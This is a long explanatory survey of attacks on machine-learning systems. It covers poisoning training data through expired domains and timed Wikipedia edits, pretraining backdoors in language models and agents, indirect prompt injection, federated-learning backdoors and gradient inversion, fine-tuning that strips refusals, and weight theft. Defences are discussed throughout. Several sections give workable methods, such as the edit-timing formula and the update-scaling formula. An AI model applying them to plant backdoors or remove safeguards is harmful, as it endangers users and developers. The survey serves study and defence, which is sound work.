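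The published list fixes the captions, so this attacker faces what NIST calls a label limit. Carlini and colleagues got around it by choosing images whose captions already suited the attack. Someone who wants a model to mistake a certain dog for a teapot can search the list for captions that mention teapots, buy the domains that host those images, and put pictures of the dog there.

Maintainers can prevent the attack by publishing each image's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The person downloading the dataset then discards any image that doesn't match. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this remedy after Carlini and colleagues contacted them, and the researchers added the check to the most popular download tool. But websites often resize or re-encode their images for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million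 were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched the originals, so the check would discard the other 1.8 million.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images, and found only one, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

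Many language models learn from Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl the live site, and instead publishes a copy of all its articles twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if an article contains a malicious edit when Wikipedia copies it, the edit stays in that copy permanently.

An attacker therefore has to know when the copying program will reach an article. The program takes nearly a day to get through the English Wikipedia, going through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady speed. Wikipedia publishes the time at which each copy starts, so the attacker can estimate

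t ≈ t₀ + (t′ − t′₀)

where t₀ is the start of the new copy, t′₀ is the start of the previous one, and t′ is when the program reached the article last time. If it got there five hours after starting and the new copy begins at midnight, the attacker should make the edit a little before 5 a.m. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within about 30 minutes.

They compared these predictions with how quickly editors had undone past vandalism, and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of English articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent. The researchers made no edits themselves. They expect that limits on editing and bans on suspicious addresses would keep a real attacker below these rates.

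Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker could still edit any article but would no longer know when to do it. This works a little like the secret key in Gmail's file classifier. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors. On the English Wikipedia, editors would catch 90 per cent of vandalism with a one-day wait, compared with about 50 per cent with a five-minute wait.

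### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier studies of poisoning in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption they would be harder to poison. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

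The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A model with this backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise. This behaviour is fairly harmless, and researchers can measure it during pretraining, whereas they can measure many worse behaviours only after further training.

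They trained 72 models in all, repeating each combination three times. Planting 250 documents was enough at every model size, and planting 100 was not enough at any. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the tokens, the attacker would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length.

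The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other tests. In one, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. In the other, it made a fine-tuned model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text.

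Anthropic's summary of the study says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier research had found harder to plant. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, but they found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

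### Getting the documents collected

Writing 250 documents is easy. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into a training set, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of inclusion for comments that an attacker posts under other people's web pages. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of the text in open training sets. To avoid posting anything on real sites, they replaced existing comments in their own copies of the pages. They then ran the pages through the filters that the developers of an open model, Olmo 3, had used to prepare its data. The chance of success is the product of three numbers:

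- 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments.
- 71.9 per cent of the planted comments survived when a program extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for format, language and quality.

This gives 0.13 per cent, or one page in about 750. At that rate an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million. They consider this feasible with automated posting.

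Most of these attempts fail because the page has no comments. By the same figures, an attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments. However, some sites block automated posts in ways that Graf and colleagues couldn't detect. Their comments also averaged only 37.5 words, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments may be too little text to plant even the gibberish backdoor.

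An attacker cannot use advertisements to plant text in training data drawn from Common Crawl, because Common Crawl saves each page before its advertisements load.

This attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will collect and has no access to the model, but can run publicly released filters on a comment before posting it. Developers who publish their data sources and filters therefore make it easier to prepare poisoned text that passes the filters. Graf and colleagues haven't measured how much this helps an attacker.

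### What survives later training

Graf and colleagues also planted text in the training data of small models to make them favour one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the attacker's preferred company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean conversations, the difference fell to 2.6 points. A model with 65 million parameters kept more of the effect, with a difference of 7.4 points after fine-tuning, which suggests that later training protects larger models better.

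Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite with a more dangerous backdoor. They targeted an agent that carries out a user's requests by running commands on the user's computer. The backdoor makes the agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker can change that program at any time without modifying the model again.

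Hu and colleagues studied an attacker who can only add text to the pretraining data and doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of its data or the format of its conversations. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which the attacker had written up to 0.1 per cent. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents, through fine-tuning, training on human preferences and practice on command-line tasks.

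The researchers compared two kinds of poison. The first was sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. The second was ordinary documents, such as manuals and notes on software changes, that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. They tested each kind on prompts containing a rare string of characters and on prompts containing a file path with a company name (Anthropic) in it. The table shows how often the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

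| Trigger | Sample conversations | Statements of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| File path with the company's name | 3.2% | 92.7% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations can overwrite a response pattern but don't correct a false belief about what a situation requires. The statements are also harder to filter because they look like ordinary technical documents. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tasks.

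With statements of fact and the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 and 92.7 per cent in larger ones. This may not contradict the findings of Graf and colleagues, who planted a general preference with no trigger. Clean fine-tuning data contains many ordinary questions and answers that could weaken such a preference, but it rarely contains the trigger. The two studies also used different training methods, and neither tested models above 4 billion parameters, so their results don't show what happens in the largest models.

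The main experiment by Hu and colleagues used the equivalent of about half a million poisoned documents, far more than 250. In a smaller test with the rare string, they used 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 per cent of the tokens, and the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. Those 2,500 documents contain roughly 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the study by Souly and colleagues. The harder behaviour therefore seems to need more poison, though the 1.4 per cent comes from a single training run, and nobody has tested the file-path trigger at such low rates.

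### Who presents the trigger and who writes the label

A backdoor attacker normally has to poison the training data and then get the trigger into an input. When the trigger was a rare string, Hu and colleagues simulated an attacker who plants it in a support ticket, a chat message or a log file that the agent reads.

The file path removes the second requirement, control over the input, because employees of the targeted company type such paths at work and so present the trigger themselves. The agent also responded to paths that weren't in the poisoned documents, so the attacker needs a good guess about what victims will type but doesn't have to know the exact names of their folders. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar possibility for face recognition, where researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Other people wear sunglasses too, so they could set off such a backdoor without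 the attacker's involvement.

Labels limit attackers mainly when someone else assigns them, as antivirus tools did for StingRay's altered apps. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks typically need more poisoned samples when the attacker doesn't control the labels. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, so the document's own text supplies the labels. The author of a web page therefore controls both the input and the labels, while someone who buys a domain that hosts training images has to accept their captions.

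### Instructions in documents that a model reads

An attacker can also influence a model through documents it reads after training. Many applications search a company's files or the web for material relevant to a user's question and add it to the model's prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in one of these documents. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and may follow instructions it finds in the data.

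Suppose the lender has a language model read each applicant's covering letter and write a recommendation for the loan officer. The refused applicant who cannot change their income or debt can still include instructions for the model in the letter. If the model follows them, the applicant has influenced the decision without seeing the model's weights or querying it.

Vassilev and colleagues list the capabilities of attackers of generative AI separately from those of attackers of predictive models. The generative AI list keeps training data control, query access and model control, and adds resource control. This is the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in while it is running. Listing resource control separately is useful because the attacker may not be a user of the system, whereas in a direct prompting attack the attacker is the main user and needs query access.

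Resource control avoids most of the obstacles to poisoning. The planted text doesn't have to pass a developer's filters or survive further training, and can take effect as soon as the model reads it. But it affects only the systems that read that document, while a backdoor from pretraining is present wherever people use the model. The attacker also has to know or guess which documents a system will read, and without query access they can't check whether the model follows the planted instructions.

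The possible damage depends on what the system can do. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that give users false answers, disrupt the service or pass a user's private information to a third party. An agent that can run commands might carry out the attacker's instructions on the user's computer. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the harm its outputs can cause. Hu and colleagues recommend similar precautions against backdoors, such as running an agent with few permissions in an isolated environment and asking a person to approve risky commands. These measures can stop a harmful command whether the attacker planted text in the training data or in a document the agent opens.

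## Federated learning, where participants see and change the model

Someone who plants text on web pages never sees the model that learns from it. In federated learning, the owners of the training data receive the model itself. These owners, called clients, may be millions of phones or a few hospitals. Google uses the method to predict the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk. Each round of training has four steps:

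1. A server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each client trains the model on its own data.
3. Each client sends back an update, which is its new parameters minus the old ones.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

A client can read all the model's weights. It can also influence the next version, which is a limited form of what NIST calls model control. It doesn't see the other clients' data or updates. The server sees the updates but not the data.

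### Replacing the model with one update

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single client can plant a backdoor in the shared model. The attacker controls everything on one or a few clients, including the updates they send, but not the averaging or the honest clients.

Let G be the current model, m the number of clients in the round and Lᵢ the model that client i has trained. The server computes

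new model = G + (1 / m) · Σ (Lᵢ − G)

If the attacker wants the new model to be X, the update to send is

m · (X − G) − (the sum of the other clients' updates)

The attacker can't see the last term, but late in training the honest updates mostly cancel out, so m · (X − G) is close enough.

Suppose ten lenders jointly train the scoring formula 2a − b − 1, and one of them wants to approve the refused applicant, who scores −1. Changing the constant from −1 to 0 would raise the score enough for approval, so the required change, X − G, is (0, 0, 1). If the dishonest lender sends that update and the other nine send zeros, averaging moves the constant only to −0.9. If it sends (0, 0, 10) instead, the constant becomes 0. But if the other nine updates add up to −0.5 for the constant, the constant ends at −0.05 and the applicant is still narrowly refused.

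Raising the constant helps every applicant, so the other lenders would probably notice. But a neural network can contain a backdoor that doesn't affect its ordinary decisions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and made a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Both backdoors work without the attacker altering an input later.

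The image classifier had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The server applied only a tenth of the average update, so the attacker had to multiply its update by 100 instead of ten. After one malicious client took part in one round, the backdoor worked almost 100 per cent of the time, and the model's ordinary accuracy didn't fall. The backdoor then faded gradually. Poisoning the client's data without scaling the update failed in this one-round test. When the attack continued over many rounds, controlling 1 per cent of clients and scaling their updates worked as well as controlling 20 per cent and only poisoning their data.

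The attacker needs to know how much to multiply its update by, but can estimate this. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest increasing the factor each round and checking how well the backdoor works in the model the server sends back.

### Capping the size of an update

The server can limit this attack by scaling any update longer than a cap S down to length S. With a cap of 1, the dishonest lender's (0, 0, 10) becomes (0, 0, 1), and the constant moves by only 0.1. If k of the m clients in a round are malicious, their updates together can move the model by at most kS/m, however well the attackers know the model. Their knowledge still helps them choose the direction, and they can push again in later rounds, though honest updates may pull the model back.

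A backdoor may need only a small change to the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested capping each participant's update and adding random noise, as in differential privacy, to limit how much any one participant can affect the model. Some of their word-prediction backdoors still worked when the attacker controlled 50 of the 1,000 clients in a round. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also made the word predictor much less accurate.

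Looking for suspicious updates is a different kind of defence, and here the attacker's knowledge matters more. An attacker who knows the detector can train the malicious model to minimise

α · (error on ordinary and backdoor inputs) + (1 − α) · (how unusual the model looks to the detector)

where α sets the balance between the two. Honest clients have very different data, so their updates vary widely and a malicious one can resemble them. The same attacker could know the cap exactly and still not exceed it.

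### Knowing what the other clients send

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) varies the attacker's knowledge while holding capability fixed. The attacker controls 20 of 100 clients, all of which take part in every round, and wants to make the model as inaccurate as possible. An attacker with partial knowledge sees the data and models on only those 20 clients, while one with full knowledge sees them on all 100. Fang and colleagues consider full knowledge unrealistic and use it to estimate the most damage their attacks could do.

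The server uses one of three rules designed to resist malicious clients. Krum picks the client model closest to its neighbours. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter, here 20 at each end, and averages the rest.

An attacker can bias the trimmed mean even though the server discards the malicious values. Suppose the attacker controls 20 of 100 participants and a parameter is about to fall. The attacker sends 20 values slightly above the highest honest one. The server discards these along with the 20 lowest honest values, so the average of the remaining 60 is too high.

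To do this precisely, the attacker must know which way the parameter is moving and what the highest honest value is. An attacker with partial knowledge estimates both from the updates that the 20 controlled clients would have sent if they were honest. In one test, this method gave the right direction for 76 per cent of the parameters. Controlling clients therefore gives the attacker a sample of honest updates as well as influence over the model.

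The table shows error rates on MNIST digits.

| Model and rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Krum | 14% | 72% | 80% |
| Logistic regression, trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 52% |
| Logistic regression, median | 13% | 19% | 29% |
| Neural network, Krum | 11% | 75% | 77% |
| Neural network, trimmed mean | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Neural network, median | 6% | 28% | 32% |

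Full knowledge always helped the attacker, but how much it helped varied widely. Against Krum, partial knowledge worked nearly as well, because the attacker can submit 20 almost identical models that count as one another's neighbours. Knowing the server's aggregation rule could matter more than seeing the other clients' updates. For example, a partial-knowledge attack designed for the trimmed mean did not raise Krum's error rate, which stayed at 14 per cent.

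Later papers divide the attacker's knowledge more finely. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who sees the honest clients' reports, one who knows only how many honest clients there are, and one who knows neither. *XFED* (2026) studies malicious clients that attack without coordinating, so they can't pool what they see.

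### How many clients an attacker can control

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, questioned whether an attacker could control 20 per cent of the clients. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 20 per cent would be 200 million phones. They estimated that a suitable phone costs about $25, so buying that many would cost $5 billion. An attacker could instead infect other people's phones, but would have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app.

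Shejwalkar and colleagues also point out that attackers who know more can usually also do more in federated learning. Someone who breaks into a phone can read the model and write the update directly, while someone who can only feed the phone false data can do neither. But they estimate that the first attacker could realistically control fewer clients, up to 0.01 per cent compared with up to 0.1 per cent for the second.

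They tested both attackers on systems with thousands of clients, starting with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10 photographs, false data lowered accuracy from 86.6 to 85.1 per cent, and direct changes to updates lowered it to 82.9. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, false data lowered accuracy from 85.4 to 85.3 per cent, and direct changes lowered it to 76.4. With a cap on the length of updates, the loss was at most about one point, and in most settings it stayed below one point even when the attacker controlled 1 per cent of clients.

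These results conflict with the claim by Fang and colleagues that a single malicious client can make a plainly averaged model useless. Shejwalkar and colleagues call that claim incorrect for real systems with many devices. They agree that one hugely scaled update ruins the model whenever the server picks a malicious client, but argue that this rarely happens. If the server picks 50 clients per round and 0.01 per cent of all clients are malicious, it picks a malicious one about once in 200 rounds.

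Their own description of real systems weakens this argument, because it allows rounds of up to 5,000 clients. At that size, about two rounds in five would include a malicious client. They also score each test by the highest accuracy the model reached, so a later collapse in accuracy might not show. Their evidence that a cap works is therefore stronger than their evidence that plain averaging is safe.

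The disagreement about robust aggregation rules comes mainly from different assumptions about how many clients are malicious. Fang and colleagues let the attacker add fake clients, which could make a 20 per cent share easy to reach. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the provider can keep fake clients out. They also exclude backdoors, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted with far fewer malicious clients than ordinary data poisoning needed.

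*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests backdoors and attacks on overall accuracy under more practical conditions and finds that earlier tests often overstate the risk. Under those conditions, results were less stable and depended more on the dataset, and several attacks either stopped working or noticeably reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

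Many earlier tests had assumed that the attacker's clients take part whenever the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker who needs at least four of those ten must control 71 clients to have a 99 per cent chance of getting them. One client's chance of being picked five rounds in a row is one in 100,000. They also doubt that the full-knowledge attacker is practical, because an attacker who waits to see every honest update before writing a malicious one might miss the deadline for sending it.

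### What the server can read in an update

The server can't see a client's data, but the client's update may reveal it. In the first training example, a borrower with a = 1 and b = 2 who repaid changed the lender's three parameters by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.04. Each weight changes by a common factor times its input, and the constant changes by that factor alone. Dividing the first two changes by the third therefore gives 1 and 2, the borrower's income and debt. If the server knows the step size, it can also work out that the borrower repaid.

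Averaging hides individual records. Suppose the client also has a borrower with a = 3 and b = 1 who defaulted, and trains on both records. The average slopes are 13, 1 and 3. Dividing the first two by the third, as before, gives 4.33 and 0.33, which match neither borrower.

With a neural network, the server can search for the data instead. This is called gradient inversion. The server starts with a guess x, calculates the gradient that x would produce, and adjusts x to reduce

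distance(gradient from x, gradient from the client)

until the two are as close as possible. According to Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Zhu and colleagues introduced this method on fairly simple networks. Geiping and colleagues then recovered higher-resolution images by comparing the directions of the gradients and favouring smooth pictures. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) describes further attacks that recover large batches, combine several rounds or extract text from language models' gradients.

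Valadi and colleagues tested a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can. They gave the server the correct labels and improved its attack. Many image networks keep running averages of their internal values, which clients may send back with their updates. Typically, a new average is 90 per cent the server's old value and 10 per cent the client's latest batch. The server knows the old value, so it can subtract that value's share and recover the batch's exact statistics.

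Even so, they conclude that reconstructing images is unlikely with modern, well-optimised classifiers and object detectors, even when a client trains on one image at a time. One of their three detectors became vulnerable, but only when clients trained it in a mode meant for making predictions. The conclusion doesn't cover a server that has a separate model of what the clients' images look like. In earlier work, the GradViT attack used such a model to reconstruct images of 224 by 224 pixels.

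It also may not apply to other kinds of data. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish project in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model on patient records to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the model weights might reveal personal information, and the providers did not extend the project.

### A server that changes the model

A server that breaks the protocol can make clients' records easier to recover from their updates. In the example with two borrowers, it could add a unit to the model that computes a − 2 and outputs zero if the result is negative. The first borrower's income is 1, so only the second borrower's record changes the unit's parameters, and dividing those changes gives exactly 3 and 1. The server can separate many records by adding many such units with different thresholds. In 2021, Fowl et al. and Boenisch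 et al. both published attacks that alter a network to isolate records this way.

Both servers receive the updates that clients send, but the active one learns more because it also controls the model that produces them. Clients can read that model too, and Valadi and colleagues cite research showing that they can detect the server's changes by inspecting the model or its gradients. A phone's owner is unlikely to look, so in practice the client's software would have to run the check.

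Secure aggregation limits what either server sees. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number. One client adds it to its update, and the other subtracts it. If two clients' slopes for the constant are −4 and 10 and their number is 500, they send 496 and −490. The server can't work out either slope, but the two values still add up to 6, as the original slopes do.

If the two borrowers belong to different clients, a server that follows the protocol again has only the mixed figures of 4.33 and 0.33. The added unit still works, because only one record affects it and the sum preserves that record's contribution. However, the server can no longer tell which client the record came from unless it sends the altered model to only one of them.

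Secure aggregation also protects malicious clients. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that a server that sees only the total of the updates can't spot a suspicious one or trace it to a client. It also can't cap each update's length unless the protocol can check lengths without revealing the updates. Of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues list, four offer secure aggregation, two offer a rule designed to resist malicious updates, and only IBM's offers both.

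## Language models that can be downloaded or fine-tuned

A client in federated learning can read the shared model and influence its next version. People who download an open-weight language model (one whose developer publishes the parameter file) can't influence anyone else's copy, but they have much more freedom with their own. If they have the hardware, they can run it as often as they like, with no provider to limit or log their requests. They can also compute gradients, read activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network), and retrain the model on any data they choose.

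White-box attackers usually have capability as well as knowledge, because most people who know all of a model's parameters know them from having the file, and anyone who has the file can change it. However, an auditor who inspects a model on the developer's computers might see every parameter without being able to copy or change any of them.

### The attacker's copy and the deployed copy

Suppose the refused loan applicant downloads the lender's formula and changes the constant from −1 to 0. The applicant's copy now approves the loan, but the lender still uses the old formula and refuses it. Changing a private copy doesn't fool anyone else's system; the copy only helps the attacker design an attack on it, as Magika's public weights did for Gmail.

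Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with making weapons. Attackers often want the answers to such requests for themselves. An attacker who removes the refusals from a private copy can get those answers, even if everyone else's copy still refuses.

A company that hosts a model can also filter requests and answers, monitor its users and close their accounts, but it can't do any of this with a downloaded copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, and that attackers may be able to use these models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

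The table compares five positions an attacker might be in.

| Position | Can read | Can change | Can query |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted chat model | Answers | Their own prompts | The deployed copy, within the provider's limits |
| Customer of a hosted fine-tuning service | Answers and their own training data | A separate version of the model, through training data and a few settings | That version and the ordinary one, within the provider's limits |
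| Downloader of open weights | All parameters and activations | Their own copy | Their own copy, without limits |
| Thief of closed weights | All parameters, and activations in their own copy | Their own copy | Their own copy without limits, and the deployed copy like any other user |
| Supplier of an altered model | All parameters and activations before release | The model that others will deploy, until they download it | Their own copy without limits, and deployed copies only if the deployer allows it |

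The fine-tuning customer can change a model without seeing its parameters, while the thief sees all the parameters and can't change the service.

### Changing a model without seeing it

In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer uploads example prompts with the desired answers and chooses a few settings. The provider trains the model on its own computers and gives the customer an address for sending requests to the new version. The customer never receives the parameters. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), providers first run classifiers on the uploaded data and reject datasets with too much harmful content.

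Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The only training setting they could control was the number of passes through the data. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction. The same kind of attack largely removed the safeguards from Llama 2, whose weights the researchers had. They tested both models on 330 instructions from 11 categories of prohibited use and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

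This attack therefore did not require seeing the weights. The customer knew no more about GPT-3.5 Turbo's parameters than an ordinary user did, but could fine-tune the model.

Screening the training data is only a partial defence. Qi and colleagues also removed the safeguards with ten examples they wrote without any explicitly toxic content. Fine-tuning on common datasets with no harmful purpose weakened the safeguards too, but less. The provider can test the new version before releasing it to the customer, but the researchers warn that backdoors could make such tests unreliable, because a customer might train the model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger.

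The provider can still filter the fine-tuned version's answers or shut that version down, which gives it more options than the developer of an open-weight model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that defences applied during or after fine-tuning require central control of the process. A developer who publishes the weights has to build the safeguard into them before release.

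### Safeguards that retraining removes

One possible safeguard is unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a capability from a finished model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove potentially harmful biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, using eight unlearning methods. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five attacks that change only the prompt and six that change the model's parameters or activations.

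The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test for the original model and four of the eight methods. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

| Model | No attack | Best attack through the prompt | Best attack on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% |
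| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Two of the five prompt attacks use the model's gradients, so they require white-box access. One is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Nasr and colleagues adapted for Gmail's file classifier. Even with white-box access, an attacker who could only write prompts did much worse than one who could change the model. With representation rerouting, changing the prompt raised accuracy by 2 points, compared with 40 for changing the model.

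The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points against six of the eight unlearning methods. Such a small number of examples could hardly have taught the model that much biology, so most of the knowledge probably survived unlearning.

Tamper Attack Resistance was the hardest method to undo, but it damaged the model. The model's score on a test of longer answers fell from 0.78 to 0.12. All the models in the study came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Che and colleagues caution that other models may behave differently.

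Hossain and colleagues studied refusals instead of unlearning. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences, and searched for the most effective settings for each attack. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, giving higher scores to answers that complied specifically and convincingly. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90 per cent of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, an attack could count even if it produced a model that agreed to everything but was too damaged to be useful. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, one model's score on the test fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

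Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Most had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but in preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93.

Some defences did work against a weaker attacker. An attack with little harmful data and few training steps raised one undefended model's score to 0.56, but the score was only 0.07 with a defence called Booster. Against the full attack, the score was at least 0.82 in every test of Booster and of the other defence that the researchers tuned in this way.

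Differences in attack strength may explain why published claims about defences vary. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by other researchers find resistance to only several hundred. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that each defence trained against simulated tampering has covered only a narrow class of attacks.

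### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Retraining can quickly restore knowledge that a model still contains. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from acquiring dangerous knowledge in the first place. They filtered out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. Filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

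They then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly disabled the safeguards added after training, but didn't raise the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

An attacker who holds a filtered model can still change any parameter, but has to find text on the subject and train the model on it for longer. The attacker can also put the relevant passage in the prompt. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models answered well when given the passage. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, prevented the models from using the passage, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and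 colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that it will be slow to retrain, because two models can give the same answers and contain the same information but learn at different speeds. They also made a change to the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* that took little compute and left its answers the same. When they fine-tuned the changed model, its accuracy on the training questions rose to about the same level as the unfiltered model's.

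Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. Their experiment is too small to establish this, with three runs of 293 updates each compared with 10,000 steps in the original study, and the filtered model still scored somewhat lower on questions outside the training set. But the proof means that slow recovery under one kind of fine-tuning does not guarantee slow recovery under another.

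*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering of pretraining data the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, and tested it on protein models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others, and larger models tended to be affected more.

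In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training steps that made a model worse at predicting the unwanted text. They used medical text as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text. This result again measures how quickly a model recovers under particular attacks, so the objection by Rosati and colleagues could apply here.

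### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can get the same control over it that a downloader has over an open model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, examines how developers could prevent such theft. It describes weights as the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. According to a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack. The potential attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, and the report defines five levels of security for developers.

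A black-box attacker who steals a model's weights becomes a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues needed many queries to recover only the last layer of OpenAI's models, whereas a thief with the weights has every layer and needs no queries. The thief can then retrain the model or remove its refusals, and the provider can't limit or monitor use of the stolen copy.

Someone who steals a copy of a model's weights changes nothing on the provider's computers, so the service keeps running as before. The thief can use the copy's gradients to design prompts and then send them to the service. However, the service may have separate filters that the thief doesn't have, so the thief can know everything about the model and still not know the whole system. An intruder who can overwrite the weights on the provider's servers has a different capability, and could affect every user without taking a copy.

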